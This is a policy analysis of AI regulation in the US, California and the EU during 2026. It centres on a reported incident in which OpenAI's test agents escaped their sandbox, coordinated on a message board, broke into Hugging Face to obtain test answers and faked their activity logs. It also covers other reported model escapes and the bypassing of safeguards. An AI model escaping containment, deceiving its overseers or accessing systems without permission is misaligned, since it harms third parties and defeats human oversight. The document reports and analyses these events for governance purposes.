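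Five days later, Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December, its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

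If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have auditors a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028. But the accord is nonbinding. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive the public, so a company that broke a published promise might face legal consequences, but one that left the accord probably would not.

### The bills before Congress

Congress was slower to act. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that members had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

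The first version of the FRONTIER Act dates from 23 July. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it with support from both parties. It would have required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). By early December one of its Democratic cosponsors, Lori Trahan, had revised it, and two more ambitious proposals had appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they would require:

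- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to verify what developers do.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent organizations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. It would turn the administration's informal practice into an explicit licensing system.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models gained new capabilities and require human oversight of AI research.

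None of the three would override stronger state laws, a change after a year in which the administration tried to get rid of them. A company could therefore face both a federal regulator and an Illinois audit.

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under SAFE almost as soon as it passed, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, they would begin on 1 September 2028. At METR's recent doubling time of about 129 days, the length of task that the best models can complete would grow about nineteenfold in between. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The emergency power partly addresses this problem, because the government could stop a dangerous release while it was still hiring evaluators and writing standards, though it would have to act without those standards, much as Lutnick did in June.

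Hashim and colleagues give a start date for only one of the three, SAFE. MONITOR's approval requirement could hardly begin at once, since the regulator would first have to be set up and the testing organizations accredited. If the government required approval before it could process applications, it would in effect ban new frontier models until it was ready.

Bills that Congress has not passed will expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce these proposals. Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the chances of a vote, but Trump could still veto any bill that passes.

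## July to December 2026: the Hugging Face breach and the first enforcement

Two days before the first version of the FRONTIER Act appeared, OpenAI confirmed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt and the known damage was small. But the agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company's computers without anyone telling them to, which is close to what legislators had been warning about since 2023. SB 53 and the EU's duties on developers were both in effect, but it is still disputed whether either law covered the breach. By early December 2026, no authority had announced a finding or a fine over it.

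### What happened in July

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the attack from start to finish. The agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts, but it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. It did not yet know whose agents they were.

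On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the breach. It had been measuring how well they could hack, and had turned off safeguards that normally stop them from doing dangerous cyber work so that it could find the upper limit. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

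One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the US government had cleared for a broad launch on 8 July. Another was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release. The company has since deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an outside review in late August. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. The review covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore has a fairly good account of what the agents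 did but little information about when OpenAI learned of it and how much it knew.

Several measures were on the books when OpenAI confirmed its role:

| Measure | Status on 21 July 2026 | Duty that might have applied |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Binding and enforceable since 1 January | Report a critical safety incident to the state |
| AI Act (EU) | Duties binding since August 2025; enforcement powers due on 2 August 2026 | Reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
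| RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed, but not binding until 1 January 2027 | None yet |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | Voluntary framework not yet finished | None |

The federal framework would probably not have helped even if officials had finished it. It gives the government access to a model before other outsiders, and OpenAI had no plans to give outsiders access to the prototype.

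Ordinary computer crime law was also in force. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told the public broadcaster KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing would likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the act punishes intentional access, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

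SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The statute, in the text archived by AGORA, defines four kinds:

| Kind | What makes it reportable | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, leads to death or bodily injury | No injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
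| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured | Control arguably lost, but no injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputed |

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". He was clearly right about the first three kinds. The third is the most surprising, because an agent can escape, attack another company and steal its data without triggering the law's loss-of-control provision.

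The fourth kind is harder to dismiss. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides it into three conditions, all of which a case must meet. Arnold and Llerena work at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, and wrote in July, before the outside review.

The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible because the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI could yet tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The faked logs that the reviewers later described make this condition much easier to meet.

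The second condition is that the deception happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This excludes tests meant to provoke deception, such as giving a model a reason to lie and watching whether it does. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking, in a controlled environment and on a specific task, so Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met this condition too. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that seems too broad a reading of the exclusion.

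Third, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the most difficult condition, because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, and was far from an event that might kill dozens of people. They also pointed out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so such an increase can't be enough to meet the condition.

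The opposing case is also reasonable. The condition is about risk, which can rise without anyone being hurt, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. OpenAI itself wrote that the incident implied that abilities measured in tests "do apply in real-world settings", which could help a state lawyer make this case.

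Snow's answer was therefore defensible on 10 August but is harder to defend now. The definition also creates a timing problem, because a developer may have to finish investigating an incident before it can tell whether it has to report it. If OpenAI's 15 days began by 21 July, they ended by 5 August, about three weeks before the reviewers published their findings. Arnold and Llerena object that the law shouldn't require a developer to have this information before reporting, because incident reports are supposed to produce it.

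### How much the missing report mattered

A report to the state would have told the public little new about this breach. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and OpenAI voluntarily published more than that. The report would also have been confidential.

The gap matters more when a company would rather keep an incident quiet. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover those cases either, according to Mission Local.

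Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". With a threshold this high, the absence of a report could mean either that nothing reportable happened or that a company broke the law, and legislators cannot easily tell which.

Arnold and Llerena would make companies report what is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risk. That would include unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. They would also give an agency power to adjust the definition and investigate, because the right questions often become clear only after an incident. In this case they wanted to know, for instance, how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether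 there had been earlier warnings.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is fair, since a small office could easily be overwhelmed by reports of minor faults. But a company could send most of them in a periodic summary, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, and send urgent reports only when someone needs to act quickly. A quarterly summary would not be a great burden on a company that already has to send the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months.

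New York and Illinois copied California's definition. Unless their legislatures change it, a similar breach in January 2027 will raise the same doubts in three states.

### The EU's research exemption

In July, the European Commission had broader rules on systemic risk than California but, unlike California, could not yet enforce them. When OpenAI confirmed its role in the breach, it had been subject to duties under the AI Act for almost a year, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine would not take effect for another twelve days. In a statement to Soares, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called this "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained of Europe's silence.

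The twelve-day wait made little practical difference to the response, because the Commission could still ask about the breach in August. The previous year without enforcement powers probably mattered more. If the Commission had held those powers from August 2025, then before any agent escaped a test it could have demanded to know how OpenAI isolated its tests, though it might not have thought to ask.

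A larger obstacle is that the Act may not cover what OpenAI was doing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exemption. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers argue these exemptions put internal testing outside the Commission's powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape from a test.

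The exemption fits the prototype well, since OpenAI used it only for research and never planned to sell it. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was a commercial product by the time Hugging Face detected the attack. If OpenAI was already offering it in the EU, the company could hardly claim it had not reached the market. OpenAI might reply that the version in the test, with its refusals reduced, was a separate research version.

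Those who want the Act to apply can also cite Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. That requirement seems inconsistent with exempting everything before release. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this argument is weaker here because OpenAI meant to test its models in isolation, even though they ended up inside a real company's systems.

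The lawyers are probably right about the prototype but have a harder case on Sol. That would be awkward for the Commission, since the prototype was the more capable of the two. If so, a developer could run its most dangerous model internally indefinitely, outside the Act, if it never sold it. The exemption made more sense when legislators assumed a model could do little harm before customers had it.

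### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being proved right, but his claim can be checked against the bill's text.

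The breach fits two of SB 1047's four kinds of safety incident well: a model autonomously doing something no user requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither required an injury or deception. The incident would still have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that, much as it could dispute the third condition in SB 53, but it would have had no other good defense. Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the breach, assuming its models exceeded the bill's compute and cost thresholds, which they very likely did.

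The case that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach is weaker. According to the text in LegiPlex, a legislative database, the bill's ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk did not cover training or reasonable evaluation. OpenAI was evaluating its models when they escaped. A lawyer could argue that an evaluation with such poor containment was not "reasonable", but that argument would have come after the breach.

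The shutdown requirement would probably have made little difference either. OpenAI controlled the machines its agents were running on and could presumably have stopped them at any time, but it first needed to notice that something was wrong and take the signs seriously.

The annual audits were more likely to have helped. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, told Mission Local that the bill would have started work on audits and required companies to take extra measures against this kind of loss of control. An auditor who looked closely at OpenAI's test environment might have found the weakness. But audits would have begun only in January 2026, and the first might not have been finished by July.

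Reporting could also have helped indirectly with prevention. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May. If that activity met SB 1047's definition, the attorney general would have heard about it within days, roughly two months before Hugging Face found intruders in its systems, and could then have asked a court to order better precautions. This benefit is plausible but unlikely, because it depends on several things going right in a state office with little technical staff.

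A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 "would have sped up state AI policy by about two years". This seems a more useful way to think about the veto than asking whether the bill would have stopped the breach. By July 2026, California would have had 18 months of incident reports under a wider definition, and its officials would have had some practice reading them.

### The bill's opponents, two years later

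Mission Local asked the eight members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 whether they had changed their minds. Most declined to comment or did not reply. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they did not regret opposing it.

Khanna said the federal government was better placed to regulate AI. He wants an AI Safety Institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for success, and called it "the exact issue that caused" the incident. His diagnosis is plausible, because OpenAI described models that were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths to do so, as one would expect after training that rewarded results with too little regard for methods. But the published facts do not establish the cause, and Arnold and Llerena listed the agents' prompts and incentives among the details still missing.

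In their 2024 letter, the members had called the bill's concerns hypothetical, which now looks wrong about loss of control. Their preference for federal rules still makes some sense in principle, because the breach involved one American company's agents attacking another, and a national authority would be the natural one to deal with it. But Congress still had not passed a law by July 2026, so a member who opposed the state bill for that reason had in practice chosen to have no rules for two years.

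The breach partly supports another objection Lofgren made in 2024, that the science of testing was too immature to write into law. OpenAI's agents escaped during the kind of test that safety laws encourage, with the safeguards off because the testers wanted an accurate result. A law that requires more testing for dangerous abilities will create more opportunities for such escapes unless it also requires containment. SB 1047 did not directly address containment, and SB 53 leaves it to each company's framework.

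### The AI Office's first questions

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes them as more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. He had found the office very cooperative until then. The office now expected companies to have worked out whether their models posed systemic risk, written their documentation and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55.

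The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its technology chief, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. The security questions included whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of, which probably would not have been near the top of the office's list before July.

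Five days later Luca Bertuzzi reported for Euronews that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the Commission was investigating both over their agents' attacks on outside organizations. Anthropic's case involved unauthorized access to three organizations. Bertuzzi wrote that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. This is the clearest example so far of what enforcement powers add, because in July the office could only have asked for more, whereas now a company that gives it incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

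In November the Commission sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. A Commission spokesperson told Maximilian Henning of the news site Rapporteur what the questions covered, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes his report.

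The first of those questions shows that, more than three months after the breach, the authority with the widest powers over these companies still had no reliable count of their incidents.

Some groups wanted the Commission to move faster. In an open letter to EU leaders, three AI policy organizations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, called on it to follow its questions with its other powers if necessary, including evaluating models itself, removing them from the market and imposing fines. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell also signed. The signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models.

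As of 24 November the Commission was still gathering information and had announced no finding or fine against either company. The dispute over the research exemption gives it good reason to prepare carefully, so this pace is not especially slow. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI had told Soares in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and four of those months had passed.

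The Commission may also find it difficult to fine a company for its conduct in July. The Act's duties applied then, but its article on fines did not apply until 2 August, so a company could argue that it can't owe a penalty that did not exist when it acted. A fine for a failure that continued after that date would be easier to defend. This may be one reason the Commission has asked what the companies changed afterwards.

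The Commission also faces political pressure. After it fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences, according to Soares. A first AI Act fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would very likely bring a similar reaction.

### The attorney general's investigation

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, noted that Bonta has unusual leverage because he was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's 2025 restructuring into a for-profit company. The approval came under a binding agreement that included security commitments, one of which was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta said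 his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

That agreement could be more useful than SB 53's reporting rule. It binds only OpenAI, but the company could breach its security commitments even if no one was injured and no model was deceptive. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If OpenAI's testing departed from its framework, the company broke the law whether or not the result was a reportable incident.

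*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania attorney general, announced a coalition of 15 states, which contended that OpenAI's experimental model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight. It said OpenAI had "released" the model, which conflicts with the company's description of it as an internal prototype. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local.

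None of these efforts had produced a public finding by early December. The restrictions on OpenAI that took effect in the meantime were self-imposed. The company deactivated the prototype, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

### OpenAI's proposal for SB 53

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

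OpenAI narrowly defined the incidents that developers would have to monitor for as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly, but it would not obviously include the model that left its test environment and posted to GitHub, or one that copied itself onto a rented server without stealing anything. A definition based on the most recent incident may miss later ones of a different kind, and an escape is worth knowing about even if the model does nothing harmful afterwards.

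Calvin still welcomed the request. He thought the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers, and that it helped to hear it from OpenAI. According to The Next Web, Pranav Dixit of *Business Insider* took the less generous view that the company could advertise its unreleased models' hacking skills and then take credit for slowing down. Both views may be right. The proposal would extend the law to internal testing, where SB 53 is weakest, and legislators can widen the definition without trusting OpenAI's motives.

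The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, which was too late. Legislators did pass two related bills, which Newsom signed in September. SB 813 sets up a system to certify independent organizations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a registry and standards for AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire an assessor or auditor, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) explains.

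### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, eleven days short of two years after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom ordered state agencies to study several of its ideas. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave them until 16 November to advise on whether the following changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' laboratories for regular audits and evaluations;
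- independent verification of the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works; and
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them those that companies had recently reported.

The last of these amounts to an admission that the existing definition had failed in its first serious case. The order placed no new duty on developers, because a governor can direct state agencies but needs the legislature to change SB 53. It did set deadlines for the September laws, under which the Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and take the first steps on auditors by 1 December.

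Newsom's office published the agencies' recommendations on 18 November, and in some respects they go further than SB 1047 did. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the state would set baseline safety standards itself and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and maintain verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

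The standards would prevent a company from satisfying the law by keeping vague promises it had written for itself, a weakness that the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI exposed. They would apply to all AI companies, which answers Newsom's own objection to SB 1047 but may be hard to justify for a start-up whose model can't do anything dangerous. The recommendations would also extend oversight to models before release, the stage at which the Hugging Face breach began.

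The proposed shutdown power depends on the reporting proposal. State officials learned of the July breach after Hugging Face had contained it, so an emergency order would have had nothing left to stop. Such an order will be useful in future only if developers have to tell the state about an escape while it is still happening. SB 53's 15-day deadline is far too long for that. Its 24-hour rule is closer, but it applies only when people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

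In late November, with less than six weeks left in his term, Newsom said he was "ready to go" on new legislation but wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). He had not called one by 26 November. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on the recommendations when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until the legislature acts, a developer whose agents break into another company's systems can still conclude that it has nothing to report, and the state's own statement supports that conclusion.

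## How long rules and institutions take to build

If California's legislature widens SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident early in 2027, developers will probably not have to follow the new version until January 2028. State bills usually take effect in the January after they pass. According to Moses, the state can act faster through a budget bill, an executive order, emergency powers or an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote.

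After a law passes, officials may still have to write detailed rules, wait for technical standards and hire staff before anyone can use the new powers. The time each stage takes varies enormously:

| Stage | A quick case | A slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a law | SB 53: under 9 months from introduction to signature | EU AI Act: 38 months from proposal to signature |
| Writing detailed rules | US rule on online shareholder forums: 8 months | US workplace safety standards: 93 months on average |
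| Agreeing technical standards | EU code of practice: just over 9 months from first meeting to final text | First standard for the AI Act: about 41 months from request to legal effect |
| Building an expert body | UK AI Security Institute: about 6 months from founding to first test results | EU AI Office: about 2 years to reach its planned size |
| Using legal powers | US export controls on Anthropic: 3 days after the model's release | EU AI Act: no finding almost 4 months after enforcement began |

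Adding up a column would overstate the total time, because governments can skip or overlap stages. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it because it needed no detailed rules or common standards. In Europe, the committee that drafts AI standards began work in 2021, three years before the AI Act became law.

### Writing the detailed rules

Congress often passes the outline of a law and leaves an agency to fill in the rest, as the federal frontier bills of 2026 would also do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has measured how long this takes. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 rules from the agency's first formal step to the final text. They took just over four years on average:

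| Agency | Average time for four rules |
|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Just over 1 year |
| Department of Transportation | Just over 3 years |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 5½ years |
| Food and Drug Administration | 7 years |

The median is about 3.4 years, but two food and drug rules that took about 10 and 14 years pull the average up. The sample is small, and GAO warned that it did not represent all agencies or rules. A rule on human space flight, a new industry at the time, took just under two years, so rules for new industries are not always slow to write.

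For most of the 16 rules, the agency spent at least as long preparing its proposal as it later spent finishing the rule. The Commerce Department published its proposal for quarterly reports from AI developers 317 days after Biden's order. If finishing the rule had taken equally long, it would have been ready in late July 2025, six months after Trump revoked the order. Even a rule finished in the last weeks of Biden's term might not have survived. GAO found that whenever the White House had changed parties since 1981, the new administration had recommended that agencies delay and reconsider its predecessor's last rules.

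Other counts give shorter times. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports the advocacy group Public Citizen's finding that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years from their first appearance on the government's regulatory agenda. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 13 months and argues that excessive delay is a problem at particular agencies rather than across the government. That median includes some rules that agencies issued almost instantly, which have little in common with a first attempt to regulate frontier models. But GAO's figures also differ greatly between agencies, which is consistent with Cato's main point.

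The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, is the best-known slow agency. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years to issue, and averaged 93 months. Officials and outside experts blamed additional procedures, changing priorities and the demanding test that courts apply to OSHA's evidence.

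Deadlines seem to speed up standard-setting. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and these took 55 months on average. The other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. Part of the difference arose because Congress also exempted at least three of the nine from steps such as public comment.

OSHA can also issue emergency standards, but as of 2012 it had not done so since 1983, because it found the evidence the statute requires hard to assemble. The SAFE AI Act, the most ambitious of the federal proposals, would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately. OSHA's experience suggests that such powers may be of little use unless officials already have a steady supply of evidence. The federal mine safety agency gets this evidence by inspecting every mine at least twice a year, and its officials told GAO that what they learned from inspections helped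 them write standards. The SAFE AI Act would also require evaluators inside AI companies, who could supply similar evidence about frontier models.

The 18-month wait for most of SAFE's other provisions is quick for an American regulator, though it may well be too slow for AI. Only three of the 16 rules GAO reviewed were finished within 18 months, and OSHA's fastest standard took 15 months. If Congress set a six-month deadline instead, the agency might miss it unless Congress also cut the number of rulemaking steps.

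### How late standards moved the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, require companies to manage risk, keep good data and allow human oversight. European standards are supposed to supply the technical detail that the rules leave out. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that follows an officially recognized standard gets a "presumption of conformity", so an authority that thinks the company has broken the law has to prove it.

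The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for standards to support the AI Act, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays, according to the Commission's revised request. The new deadline was August 2026, the month companies would have to comply. In September 2025 the first standards were still not expected until the second half of 2026, according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Companies would have had almost no time to apply them before the compliance date.

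The presentation attributed the delay to the novelty of the subject, the need for consensus and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. Representatives from more than 20 countries were taking part. An existing international standard for managing AI could not be used instead because its goals and definitions did not match the Act's. International standards are also slow to develop. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complained that the AI risk management standard from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organizations, took four to five years.

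In October 2025 the European standards bodies took emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the national members approved a draft in the public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and address any comments in the next version.

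The first standard for the EU AI Act, on quality management, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was about 41 months after the first request for standards, which covered ten areas.

In April 2025 a Commission spokesperson had already told Kroet (2025) that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" if the standards were late. On 19 November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the high-risk rules would apply only after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. Companies would then have six more months for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, and twelve for AI built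 into regulated products such as medical devices. The rules would begin by 2 December 2027 for the first group and by 2 August 2028 for the second, even if the standards were not ready.

Parliament and the Council preferred to make those last two dates the actual start dates. But they could not agree on the whole package, and a 12-hour negotiation that began on 28 April 2026 failed, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*. The final regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, and postponed the first group of rules by 16 months and the second by a year. In the preamble, Parliament and the Council explained that the standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules.

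The postponement was reasonable for companies that had been promised standards and did not have them. But it also meant that the standards bodies, by being late, changed when a law passed by elected legislators would apply. The Commission's conditional version would have made this worse, because some of the experts on the drafting committee work for companies that the rules will bind, and every month of slow drafting could have delayed the rules by another month. Fixed dates remove that incentive to draft slowly, as long as legislators do not move them again.

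The EU passed the Omnibus in less than eight months, compared with 38 for the original Act. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, less than five months after the regulation's adoption. A ban of this kind can start quickly because companies can understand it without an elaborate standard.

The rules for frontier models were not delayed, partly because they relied on the code of practice rather than these standards. The experts who drafted the code consulted widely but did not need everyone to agree. However, following the code gives a company no presumption of conformity. Accepting that drawback for faster rules seems worthwhile when the technology changes every few months. The standards bodies' emergency measures of October 2025 similarly reduced the number of drafters and votes.

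### The UK's quick start

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute had a head start because it grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023. By spring 2024 it had found that leading models had PhD-level knowledge of biology and that simple tricks could defeat their safeguards, according to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki.

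The UK government could build its AI Security Institute quickly because the institute did not need a new law and had more freedom than the EU's AI Office over pay and hiring. It now has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1 billion. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister.

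The institute has done a good deal without legal powers. Companies let it test their models before release, and its hacking exercises provided some of the best public evidence about Claude Mythos Preview. It also reacts quickly. In late July 2026, within two weeks of Hugging Face's disclosure, it was testing how Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in cyber exercises. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions across 122 runs, some of which reached real systems, but found no resulting harm.

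The institute can object to a release but cannot stop it. In a House of Lords debate of June 2026, printed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch. Some could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The member complained that Anthropic had released the model regardless, and asked for a legal power to delay or prevent launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models. Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before launch, which is one purpose of testing early.

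Public testing can also make people overconfident. According to Westminster Brief's record of a May 2026 debate, Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's work had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images. This is slightly unfair to the institute, which concentrates on weapons, hacking and loss of control, but it shows that a good evaluation achieves little if nobody has to act on it.

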